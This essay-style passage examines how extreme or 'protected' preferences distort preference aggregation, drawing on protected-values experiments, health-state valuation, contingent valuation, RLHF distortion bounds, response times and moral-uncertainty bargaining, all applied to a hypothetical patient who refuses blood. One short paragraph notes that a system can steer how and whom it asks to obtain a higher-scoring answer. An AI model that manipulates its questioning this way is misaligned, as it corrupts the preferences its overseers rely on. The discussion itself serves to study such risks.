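In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that the absolute values people resist trading for other goods, particularly money, express rules about actions rather than about consequences. This distinction helps explain how Jehovah's Witnesses behave. A Witness who agrees to an operation accepts a small risk that a nurse will give blood by mistake. If receiving blood were infinitely bad, no operation could be worth that risk, but a rule against consenting to blood allows the operation.

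The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when others weigh such values. He calls an exchange of something sacred for money a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator choosing between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he chose the boy. If the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* likewise describes people responding to such proposals with moral outrage and refusing outright to consider costs and benefits. People therefore have a social reason to say "never", whatever they would do in private.

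In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold these values in seven experiments, each with about 50 people, mostly students. In the first, participants considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and in 57 per cent of cases said that no benefit could justify the action. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would, they found one in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

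In a later experiment, participants looked for counterexamples to some values, while other values went unchallenged. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent among the challenged values but went from 46 to 47 per cent among the unchallenged ones, so answering twice doesn't explain the fall. Baron and Leshner also asked people who had called cuts to two government programmes unacceptable to choose between them. In about two thirds of cases, participants saw nothing immoral in cutting one programme to spare the other.

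The most informative experiment varied the probability of harm. Participants acted as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. The second column covers cases in which they had said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then.

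| Probability of harm | Approval with a protected value | Approval without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

An infinite weight on the harm would rule out approval in every row. Baron and Leshner admit that people may treat a tiny probability as zero, but in their last experiment people with protected values were also as sensitive to the amount of harm as people without them. They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

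In about 15 per cent of the cases with a protected value, the participant approved the wheat at a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 but not at 1 in 100,000. If we take those answers as judgements of expected value, they give the harm a finite weight, between 100,000 and 10,000,000 times that of the benefit. A system that learned from these answers would be right to infer extreme stakes. In another 57 per cent of cases, the participant refused even at the lowest risk.

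These experiments are a poor guide to people like Ana. The participants answered hypothetical questions, so they lost nothing by refusing or giving in. The first experiment's interviewer also invited them to back down by suggesting that some of their values might not really be protected. Other research has found more stability. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values made the same choices whether the outcomes appeared as gains or as losses, while people with few such values changed theirs. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated the common finding that people with protected values ignore quantities, but only with one of two methods of measuring preferences.

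### Health states worse than death

Health economists have dealt with extreme answers for decades because they need an average value for every state of health. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The original version rates each on three levels of severity, which makes 243 possible states. A value set gives every state a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. Multiplying that number by the years a person spends in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments.

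The numbers come from interviews that use the time trade-off method. If a respondent finds 10 years in some state just as good as 6 years in full health, its value is 0.6. For states worse than death, the interviewer asks a different question. The respondent can die at once, or live for $10-x$ years in the bad state followed by $x$ years in full health. The interviewer varies $x$ until the respondent finds the two equally good. Because death counts as 0, the value $v$ of the state must satisfy

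$$(10-x)\,v+x=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=-\frac{x}{10-x}$$

*Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) explains where this formula goes wrong. The British survey behind the first value set varied $x$ in three-month steps, so a respondent who would need 9 years and 9 months of full health to make up for 3 months in a state gave it a value of −9.75/0.25 = −39. The lowest possible value would have been −9 with one-year steps and −119 with one-month steps. If a respondent would not accept the state for any length of time, its value for them is minus infinity, and so is the average for any sample that includes them.

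One person's answer can dominate the average even if it is finite. If 99 people value a state at 0.4 and one person values it at −39, the average is 0.006, about as bad as death. *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches* (Craig and Busschbach, 2009) shows that the plain averages for some states go as low as −9 in the British data. Plain averages of the American answers would put 203 of the 243 states below death, according to *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011).

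Most researchers never encounter extreme preferences because their questions exclude them. Of the 369 time trade-off studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, 333 assumed that every health state was better than death. Like a model that rejects hypotheses of extreme stakes, these studies ruled out such preferences in advance, so anyone who would rather die than live in a certain state had no way to say so.

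Some respondents to choice surveys won't rank any living state below death. On the usual model of choice, the distance between death and the worst living state is infinite for them. But *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* points out that these respondents may still give up some length of life for better health, so their refusal doesn't mean that they accept no trade-offs at all.

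### Three ways to stop at minus one

Analysts who do allow negative values usually transform them so that none is below −1. The three common methods resemble treatments of value hypotheses:

- Truncation replaces every value below −1 with −1, which is clipping.
- The monotonic transformation replaces $v$ with $v/(1-v)$, a saturating transform. Putting in the formula for $v$ reduces it to $-x/10$.
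- The linear transformation divides every negative value by 39. It rescales the answers below death and leaves those above it alone.

| Years of full health needed ($x$) | Original value | Truncation | Monotonic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.003 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −9 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −1 | −0.975 | −1 |

The linear method keeps the ratios between negative values but puts states worse than death on a different scale from states better than death. Suppose a year in some state is bad enough to cancel out a year in full health. Preventing that year should count as much as adding a healthy one, but after the linear transformation it counts for only a thirty-ninth as much. Rescaling a whole value hypothesis avoids this distortion.

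The choice of method greatly affects the published values. Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) used the monotonic transformation in *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*. Switching to the linear one changed the values of the 243 states by 0.085 on average, and 79 of them by more than 0.1.

A difference in method can look like a difference between nations. Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of transformation of negative utilities*, calculated the average change in value when a patient moves from one EQ-5D state to another. It was 0.345 in the published British values, which used the monotonic method, and 0.246 in the American ones, which used the linear method. When Augestad and colleagues treated both countries' answers the same way, the gap of 0.099 shrank to between 0.020 and 0.046, so more than half of it came from the difference in method.

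*The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death* (Lamers 2007) compared all three methods on answers from 298 Dutch respondents. Statistical models predicted the values best after the linear transformation and worst after truncation. That is weak evidence for the linear method, since dividing the extreme answers by 39 also leaves less variation to predict. Lamers calls the choice of method arbitrary and suggests considering medians instead of means. In the example where one of 100 people answered −39, the median would be 0.4, but it would still be 0.4 if 49 of them had.

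There is also no agreed reason to stop at −1. Tilling and colleagues argue that a year of extreme pain might cancel out two years of full health, which would make its value −2. They also report that Richardson and Hawthorne argued for a floor of only −0.25, partly because they believed that nobody can experience a state as bad as −1.

Craig and Busschbach leave the answers alone and change how they combine them. The usual average treats each respondent's error as an error in the value of a year. They treat it as an error in the value of a whole episode, so that an answer about 3 months in a state carries much less weight than one about 10 years. Suppose one respondent values a state at 0.5 and another values it at −39. The plain average is −19.25, but Craig and Busschbach's estimate is

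$$\frac{10\times5-0.25\times9.75}{10^2+0.25^2}\approx0.475$$

This method has a clearer theoretical basis than dividing by 39, but the people who can tolerate the least time in a state have the least influence on its value, and the second respondent has almost none. Truncation would have given an average of −0.25.

### Leaving people out

Some surveys also exclude people who give too many extreme answers. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L* reports that European studies left out respondents with extreme values or missing answers. In the Canadian survey, each respondent valued five states, and Bansback and colleagues took rating four or five of them worse than death as a sign that the respondent had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. Of the 2,033 people who finished, 527 gave that many such ratings.

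Many of those 527 probably were careless. The rule and the survey's other checks excluded 888 people in all, and putting them back lowers the value of having some problems with walking and no others from 0.84 to 0.49. It's hard to believe that so many Canadians would give up half their lives to avoid that. But the rule would also exclude someone who rated four states below death because they would sincerely rather die than depend on others.

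Researchers also disagree about whether negative answers contain much information. *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1* starts from the finding that negative answers hardly vary with the severity of the state, and explores counting them all as 0. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, reply that they only seem not to vary because the negative answers are analysed on their own. Suppose one person values a bad state at −0.8 and a worse one at −0.9, and another values them at 0.1 and −0.1. Both people think the second state is worse, yet the average negative answer rises from −0.8 to −0.5 because it now includes the second person's answer. An analyst who looked only at the negative answers could mistake these consistent preferences for noise.

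Newer surveys change the question by giving respondents who consider a state worse than death extra years of full health to trade, a method described in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*. In the usual version, respondents compare a shorter healthy life with 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state. Anyone who would rather die immediately than live those 20 years gives the state a value of −1, the lowest possible in this version.

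*New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* points out that this person might have gone lower if the interviewer had offered more years to trade, so it records the answer as "−1 or lower". Statisticians call this censoring. Unlike truncation, it records that the true value is unknown, but a model then has to estimate how far below −1 the value might be, usually by assuming a normal distribution. That assumption affects how probable the model considers extreme values, just as a designer's prior on large stakes would.

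*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used the composite method and a censored model for a newer, five-level version of the questionnaire. The worst health state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the old British set. The researchers also let participants review their answers and excluded any they said they would reconsider. A respondent who really meant −1 could therefore confirm it, which the Canadian rule did not allow.

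### Very high bids and protest answers

Environmental economists face the same difficulty with money. In contingent valuation, they ask people how much they would pay to protect something with no market price, such as a forest. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person says the forest has infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everybody else says. If another person says the same about a hospital that needs the money, the averages can't show which should get it.

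A few answers can greatly affect a survey's result. Suppose 100 households are asked what they would pay to protect a forest from logging. Seventy say \$20, 9 say \$200, 20 say \$0 and one says \$100,000. Of the 20 that say \$0, 8 don't care about the forest and 12 are protesting because they think the logging company should pay.

| Treatment of the answers | Average per household |
|---|---|
| Keep every answer | \$1,032 |
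| Reduce the highest bid to \$1,000 | \$42 |
| Drop the highest bid | \$32 |
| Drop the highest bid and the 12 protests | \$37 |

Removing a single bid cuts the average by 97 per cent. Dropping the protests then raises it by 14 per cent, because the calculation now assumes that protesters value the forest as much as everyone else. That assumption may be wrong in either direction. A household angry enough to protest may care more than average, in which case even \$37 is too low. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) warns that some answers of this kind express moral opinions about actions, so neither zero nor infinity should be averaged in as if it were a price.

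Trimming the bid of \$100,000 is easier to justify than trimming Ana's stakes. A household can't pay more than it has, so an analyst can compare the bid with its income and treat an impossible bid as figurative. But if the question is how much money would make up for losing the forest, income sets no limit, and "no amount" could be a true answer.

Survey designers often ask people whether they would pay a particular amount, yes or no, so that nobody can name an enormous sum. If the highest price in the survey is \$250, the designer learns only that those who agree to it would pay at least \$250. Any higher figure comes from the statistical model, as does any exact value assigned to an answer of "−1 or lower".

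### What comparisons miss about a minority

A time trade-off asks people how much they would give up, whereas developers of language models mostly ask only which of two answers is better. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies what this method loses when users disagree.

They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and assume that users choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number $\beta$. A training method sees only the choices. Its distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of the ratio

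$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve}}{\text{average utility that the trained model achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. With a distortion of 5, users could get a fifth of the average utility they might have had.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

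which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Their proof uses a small minority with an intense preference. Suppose that $\beta$ is 10 and there are many possible answers. For 4.8 per cent of users, answer A is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For everybody else, A is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.01.

In a vote between A and any other answer, the minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority barely cares and chooses A 47.5 per cent of the time. Overall, A gets half the votes. The other answers also get half the votes against one another, so every comparison is an even split. But A is worth 0.048 to the average user and each of the others only 0.0095, so choosing A would be five times as good. Even with unlimited data of this kind, nobody could identify A as the best answer.

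The minority's intensity disappears for the same reason Ana's did when she always refused. When a choice is already almost certain, a wider gap in value between the options hardly changes it. With several comparisons from each user, an elaborate method could identify the group that always chooses A. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to any method that gives little weight to an answer that loses every head-to-head vote, as most respected voting rules do.

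The table gives the main results for large $\beta$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual approach, uses one reward model for everybody. Nash learning looks for a model whose answers get at least half the votes against those of any other permitted model.

| Method | No limit on changing the starting model | Limit on KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
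| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | at least about $\beta$, and at most in proportion to $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no upper limit |

Nash learning therefore does as well as any method can in the worst case. The usual approach can do far worse, either by neglecting a minority or by giving it too much weight. Suppose that $\beta$ is 10 and that 1 user in 2,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. The rest value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If developers compare A and B almost exclusively with C, B wins 0.055 per cent of its comparisons, mostly because of the few users who prefer it, and A wins only 0.037 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the limit on KL divergence keeps the language model from giving answer C, training makes it give B, even though users value A 200 times as much on average.

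Gölz and colleagues cap every utility at 1, but their result also shows how the unavoidable distortion grows with the stakes. In their model, $\beta$ equals the reliability parameter $\alpha$ times the largest stakes anyone can have. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and stakes of up to 1,000,000 days, $\beta$ is 100,000 and the unavoidable distortion is about 50,000. A developer who finds no extreme preferences in anonymous comparisons has therefore learned almost nothing about whether any exist.

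### Overriding a commitment and obeying a false one

Courts have dealt with both mistakes. In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash, even though a nurse had found a card in her purse refusing blood under any circumstances. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but she sued and won \$20,000 in damages, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. In a 1992 English case, a pregnant woman who was not a Witness refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, who was. The Court of Appeal allowed doctors to transfuse her because her mother had pressured her and the staff had falsely reassured her about the alternatives.

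Overriding someone's preference is usually the worse error when they have a settled commitment and bear the consequences themselves. Malette had signed a card in advance refusing blood transfusions, and the danger was to her own life. She also had little reason to exaggerate her objection, since anyone who does so may die as a result. The only reason to override her was the doctor's view of what was good for her.

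There is less reason to defer to an extreme preference when other people would bear the consequences. Courts in many countries allow doctors to transfuse children whose parents refuse on religious grounds, because the parents' commitment would put the child at risk. People also have more reason to exaggerate in such cases. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators sometimes claim an absolute value as a ploy. A system that deferred to every such claim would reward whoever made the largest one, and it couldn't satisfy two people who made opposite claims.

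Public budgets spread the cost across people who never meet. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise on which treatments the health service in England should pay for. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes how the new British values would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY rose by a median of 59 per cent for non-cancer medicines that improve quality of life without extending life, and fell by a median of 12 per cent for cancer medicines. NICE accepted that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. It confirmed the change in August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article from the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body.

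The lowest value hardly moved between the two British sets, so extreme answers probably weren't the main reason for these changes. But the changes show how patients are affected when average values shift. If one respondent's −39 went into the average unadjusted, money would move towards patients in that state and away from everybody else, based on an interview in which that respondent gave up nothing. Acting on a false answer would be the worse error here, and a limit on each respondent's influence is easy to defend. But with that limit, patients in a state that really is that bad will get less than they should.

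Sometimes either error would harm the person herself. The woman in the English case could have died for a belief that she may not have held, and a patient who wakes to find that doctors have overridden her faith can't undo that either. The stakes are enormous whichever way the doctors decide, so the size of the stakes can't settle such cases, and the doctors need to know where the evidence for the commitment came from. A signed card, or years of refusals that involved sacrifice, is much better evidence of it than a heavy tail in a system's prior.

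A single utility function also combines two demands that hospitals treat separately. Ana may want her doctors not to give her blood, and also to do everything else they can to save her. Granting the first wish has little effect on other patients. The second could take up an intensive care bed for weeks, and if avoiding blood counts as worth a million days, a system that adds up utilities would give her that bed ahead of almost anyone. A hospital can respect her refusal completely and still judge her need for the bed by the same standard as everyone else's.

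## Testing an extreme hypothesis and limiting its influence

If a system concludes that avoiding blood is worth a million days to Ana, the number may reflect her values, or it may come from the prior, a wrong estimate of her reliability or a badly worded question. These explanations imply different behaviour, so a designer can look for evidence of which is right before deciding how to use the number.

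### Evidence about the size of the stakes

The most direct evidence is what Ana has given up. If she refused blood knowing that this would add 500 days to her hospital stay, her stakes are probably above 500 days, but her refusal doesn't show how far above. If she accepted blood to shorten her stay by 20 days, her stakes are probably below 20 days.

Gambles can reveal stakes far larger than anything Ana could give up outright. Suppose an operation would get her home 50 days earlier but carries a small risk of a mistaken blood transfusion. If avoiding blood is worth a million days to her, she should accept the operation only when the risk is below 1 in 20,000. If it is worth 1,000 days, she should accept any risk below 1 in 20. The risk at which she changes her mind therefore measures her stakes, provided she judges small probabilities correctly. If she treats every small risk as ten times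 larger than it is, she will seem to care ten times as much as she does. And if she objects to consenting to blood rather than to receiving it, she may accept high risks of a mistaken transfusion, which would make her stakes look small.

The designer can also measure the stakes in more than one unit. Suppose leaving hospital a day earlier is worth \$200 to Ana. If she would stay up to 1,000 extra days or pay up to \$200,000 to avoid a transfusion, the two answers agree. If she would stay 1,000 extra days but pay only \$2,000, and could afford more, the answers differ by a factor of 100, and at least one of them results from how she was asked. Stakes that vary this much between units should count for less, as should stakes that appear only when a particular relative is in the room.

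Reflection is another test. A preference is more likely to be real if it survives accurate information about the consequences, a few weeks' delay and the best available counterexamples. Some of the protected values in Baron and Leshner's experiments did not survive counterexamples. Questioners have to be careful, however, because if they persist they can also talk people out of sincere commitments.

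### What response times add

How long someone takes to decide is cheap evidence. Even experiments that were not designed to study response times have time stamps, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out. Most of this research uses the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up in a person's mind, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Let $v$ be the difference in value between the options, which sets the average speed of the build-up, and let $a$ be the height of the threshold, which represents the person's caution. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time:

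$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \bar t=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The formula for $P$ is the Boltzmann rule with $\alpha=2a$, so choices again depend only on a product, here of stakes and caution. Multiplying the stakes by ten and dividing the caution by ten, which leaves that product unchanged, makes decisions 100 times faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and response times together can therefore separate stakes from caution.

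Response times help most when choices hardly vary. With $a=1$, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the probability of choosing the better option only from 99.75 to 99.9994 per cent, but it halves the average decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, systems identified people's favourite options more reliably when they used response times as well as choices.

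Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a small reward today and a larger one a day to a year later. They pooled the choices anonymously and tried to recover the participants' average preferences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while a method without response times levelled off at about 0.993. But these scores measure only how well each method recovered the relative importance of money and delay. Because the participants' caution was unknown, the overall scale of their preferences was also unknown. The experiment therefore could not test whether response times reveal the size of anyone's stakes.

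In theory, the method overcomes the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for anonymous comparisons. With enough data, a developer could find the option with the highest average utility even if only a small minority cared intensely about it. But the proof that the method works assumes that everyone is equally cautious and that the strength of preferences has an upper limit, or at least a thin tail.

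People probably aren't equally cautious. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) attributes the threshold to both the task and the person, so Ana may hesitate over blood because the decision is grave rather than because she has doubts. The model also fixes the size of the random fluctuations. If the fluctuations and her caution both grew in proportion to the stakes, as they might if her brain adapted to the range of values offered, her choices and response times would be the same whether the stakes were 10 days or a million.

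Even if the model is right, we can't use it to measure enormous stakes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and Ana takes 5 seconds on average to decide when the stakes are 10 days. The model then predicts about a tenth of a second at 1,000 days and a ten-thousandth of a second at 1,000,000. Reading the question takes longer than either, so a quick refusal is compatible with stakes of either size, and with habit. A long hesitation is more informative because it counts against enormous stakes, unless she was being unusually careful.

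### Asking her

Chan and van der Schaar point out that uncertainty about a reward function can show where a system needs more data. The obvious way to get more data about Ana is to ask her. Suppose she wakes up, and the extreme hypothesis has a probability of 0.2.

Under plain averaging, the system would recommend bloodless treatment if it did not ask her. A truthful answer would change this only if the ordinary hypothesis is true, in which case it would save her 10 days, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 days. Clipping at 100 gives the same recommendation and value. Under rescaling, the system would transfuse her if it did not ask, so an answer helps only if the extreme hypothesis is true, and its expected value is 0.2 × 1, or a fifth of the common range. Under rejecting, no answer can change the recommendation, so the system has no reason to ask.

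People sometimes misunderstand questions or give the answer they think others want. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in ten is wrong.

| Treatment | Recommendation without asking | Value of a truthful answer | Value if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | bloodless | 8 days | 0 |
| Clipping at 100 | bloodless | 8 days | 5.2 days |
| Rescaling both ranges to 1 | transfuse | 0.2 of the range | 0.1 of the range |
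| Rejecting | transfuse | 0 | 0 |

Under plain averaging, asking Ana doesn't help if her answer is even slightly unreliable. If she says that she would accept blood, the probability of the extreme hypothesis falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, but the hypothesis still determines the recommendation unless its probability falls below 1 in 100,000. Her answer could bring it that low only if fewer than about 1 in 25,000 such answers were wrong. Plain averaging can therefore make a system ignore her when she says she would accept blood, just as rejecting the hypothesis makes it ignore her when she says she would refuse.

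Doctors sometimes have no time to ask. If a truthful answer is worth 8 days, plain averaging justifies keeping Ana in hospital up to 8 days longer to get it, but a patient who is bleeding heavily may not be able to wait an hour. Her doctors then have to rely on a signed card or on someone who knows her.

The asker can also influence the answer. A system that expects a higher score from one answer has an incentive to choose how, when and whom to ask so that it gets that answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks whichever parent will say "banker". Having someone else write and ask the question reduces the system's opportunity to do this.

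### Exaggeration and budgets of influence

Ana has no reason to exaggerate if her answer affects only her own treatment. But if she and Ben compete for the surgical team and the hospital relies on the stakes they report, both gain by exaggerating. A cap limits the stakes they can report, but both then have a reason to report the maximum.

The hospital could instead give each patient a fixed amount of influence. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 points to divide among three decisions: who gets the surgical team, the single room and the morning physiotherapy session. Ana no longer gains by saying that everything matters to her a million times more, because her points still add up to 100. If she puts more points on the surgical team, she has fewer left for the room and the physiotherapy.

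She can still gain by misreporting her priorities. If she cares most about the surgical team but knows Ben will put no points on it, she can win it with one point and put the other 99 elsewhere. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no way of combining utility functions is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one party dictate the result. It also reports that variance normalisation resists some strategic distortion when the parties don't know one another's utilities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the more modest aim of limiting how much anyone who labels training data can gain by misreporting.

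A budget can limit the influence of hypotheses as well as people. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores an approach that gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to its probability. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a person might donate 60 per cent of their earnings to the cause that one theory favours. The theory would get no more if it attached a million times as much value to that cause. But doctors can't give Ana 20 per cent of a bloodless treatment, so a budget for hypotheses about her values needs another way to settle a single choice.

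### Bargaining between hypotheses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Their rule adapts the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems and chooses the option, or the lottery between options, with the highest value of

$$\prod_h \left(u_h(o)-d_h\right)^{p_h}$$

Here $d_h$ is the value on hypothesis $h$ of a fallback, meaning what would happen if the parties failed to agree.

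Suppose the fallback gives each hypothesis the value of its worst option, and let $q$ be the chance of bloodless treatment. If the extreme hypothesis has a probability of 0.2, the product is

$$(1{,}000{,}000\,q)^{0.2}\,\bigl(10(1-q)\bigr)^{0.8}$$

The 1,000,000 and the 10 multiply the whole expression by a constant, so they don't affect which $q$ is best. The best $q$ is 0.2, so Ana would have a 20 per cent chance of bloodless treatment and an 80 per cent chance of a transfusion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options and this fallback, the chances match the probabilities whatever the stakes.

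Few doctors would draw lots over a transfusion, but if lotteries are banned, the rule can't choose between transfusion and bloodless treatment. Each leaves one hypothesis with no gain, so the product of the gains is zero for both. Suppose the doctors can also offer the blood product, which is halfway between the other treatments on the ordinary hypothesis and nearly as good as bloodless treatment on the extreme one. It is the only option for which the product of the gains is above zero, so the rule chooses it even if the extreme hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion.

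The choice of fallback can also restore the influence of extreme stakes. Suppose the fallback is to stop treating Ana, which is 10,000 days worse than bloodless treatment on both hypotheses. On the extreme hypothesis, stopping is still 990,000 days better than a transfusion. The rule allows only options that are at least as good as the fallback on every hypothesis, so it can't give her more than a 1 per cent chance of a transfusion, however improbable the extreme hypothesis is. If that hypothesis has a probability above about 1 in 100,000, the rule selects bloodless treatment for certain, just as plain averaging does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such cases and admit that no choice of fallback is uniquely compelling.

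The verdict also depends on which decisions the system considers together. Suppose Ana's doctors must also choose between a specialist rehabilitation clinic, which is better by 100 on the ordinary hypothesis, and one near her family, which is better by 10 on the extreme one. If the system handles the two decisions separately, with each hypothesis's worst option as the fallback, it draws lots for both. If it handles them together, it chooses bloodless treatment and the specialist clinic for certain, because on each hypothesis that combination gets the more important decision right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence a serious defect and tentatively prefer averaging with rescaled values.

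### A parliament of hypotheses

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a metaphor. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

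For Ana, the extreme hypothesis would have 20 delegates and the ordinary one 80. If the only question is whether to transfuse her, the delegates have nothing to trade, and transfusion wins by 80 votes to 20. If they also have to choose a clinic, the ordinary delegates expect 0.8 × 110 = 88 units from voting on each question separately. Trading bloodless treatment for the specialist clinic gives them 100 units and gives the extreme delegates nearly everything they want, so both sides accept the trade.

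Newberry and Ord's main defence against fanaticism is that a hypothesis can't get more delegates by attaching higher stakes to its preferences. They also stipulate that the delegates don't know the real voting rule, and suggest that a similar stipulation could stop delegates from misrepresenting their preferences. A designer can make such stipulations only about imaginary delegates, not about real patients.

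Extreme stakes regain some influence when the parliament considers many decisions at once. In the example with two decisions, the ordinary delegates gain from the deal only if the extreme hypothesis has a probability above 1 in 11. If the two sides instead disagree about 1,000 decisions, each worth 10 on the ordinary hypothesis, and the extreme delegates will concede all of them except the one about blood, that threshold falls to 1 in 1,000. Handling each decision separately prevents such trades, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that it can make choices cyclical, or produce a series of choices that is worse than some alternative series according to every theory. A single negotiation over all of life's decisions would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out its result.

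### Guarding against the worst case

Bargaining and parliaments usually reduce the influence of extreme hypotheses, while rules designed for caution often increase it. Without the limit on rewards, Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule would recommend bloodless treatment for Ana whenever both hypotheses fit the data, regardless of their probabilities. This is because a transfusion could lose her 1,000,000 days, while bloodless treatment could lose her only 10.

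A less drastic rule uses conditional value at risk, which is the average result in, say, the worst 5 per cent of cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximises a mixture of this measure and the ordinary average over reward functions. In its experiments, the mixture performed better overall than a worst-case rule or a rule that ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to more complex tasks.

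Suppose the extreme hypothesis about Ana has a probability of one in a million, and we measure each treatment's loss against the best treatment under the same hypothesis. Transfusing her loses 1 day on average and bloodless treatment loses 10, so plain averaging favours the transfusion. Conditional value at risk instead averages the loss over each treatment's worst 5 per cent of cases. Transfusing loses an average of 20 days in those cases, because they contain all of its expected loss, while bloodless treatment still loses 10, so this measure favours bloodless treatment.

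The extreme hypothesis now prevails at a probability of 1 in 2,000,000, instead of 1 in 100,000. Giving equal weight to the ordinary average and the worst 5 per cent raises this threshold only to about 1 in a million. Clipping values at 100 instead raises it to 1 in 200, which is still below the threshold of 1 in 11 for an ordinary average of clipped values.

The system's recommendation depends on how the designer measures losses. If transfusion is the reference outcome, its value is zero under both hypotheses, so it seems to carry no risk. The worst cases for bloodless treatment are then the ones where the ordinary hypothesis is true, so the system recommends a transfusion until the probability of the extreme hypothesis reaches about 95 per cent.

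A system usually estimates these quantities from samples. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) generated 100,000 possible reward functions for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. A sample of that size has about a 1 in 10 chance of containing a one-in-a-million hypothesis, so an estimate of conditional value at risk would usually leave that hypothesis out.

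Brown and Niekum use their samples to calculate a level of performance that a plan will reach with high probability, such as 95 per cent. They propose this for evaluating plans, but a designer could also use it to choose between plans. While the extreme hypothesis has a probability below 5 per cent, the system can be 95 per cent confident that transfusing Ana loses nothing, whereas bloodless treatment probably loses 10 days. It therefore recommends the transfusion, however large the stakes are under the extreme hypothesis. Above 5 per cent, the system can no longer rule out a loss of 1,000,000 days from transfusing with 95 per cent confidence, so it recommends bloodless treatment. The extreme hypothesis has no influence below that threshold, but it keeps its probability, so a few refusals that involve large sacrifices can still raise it above 5 per cent.
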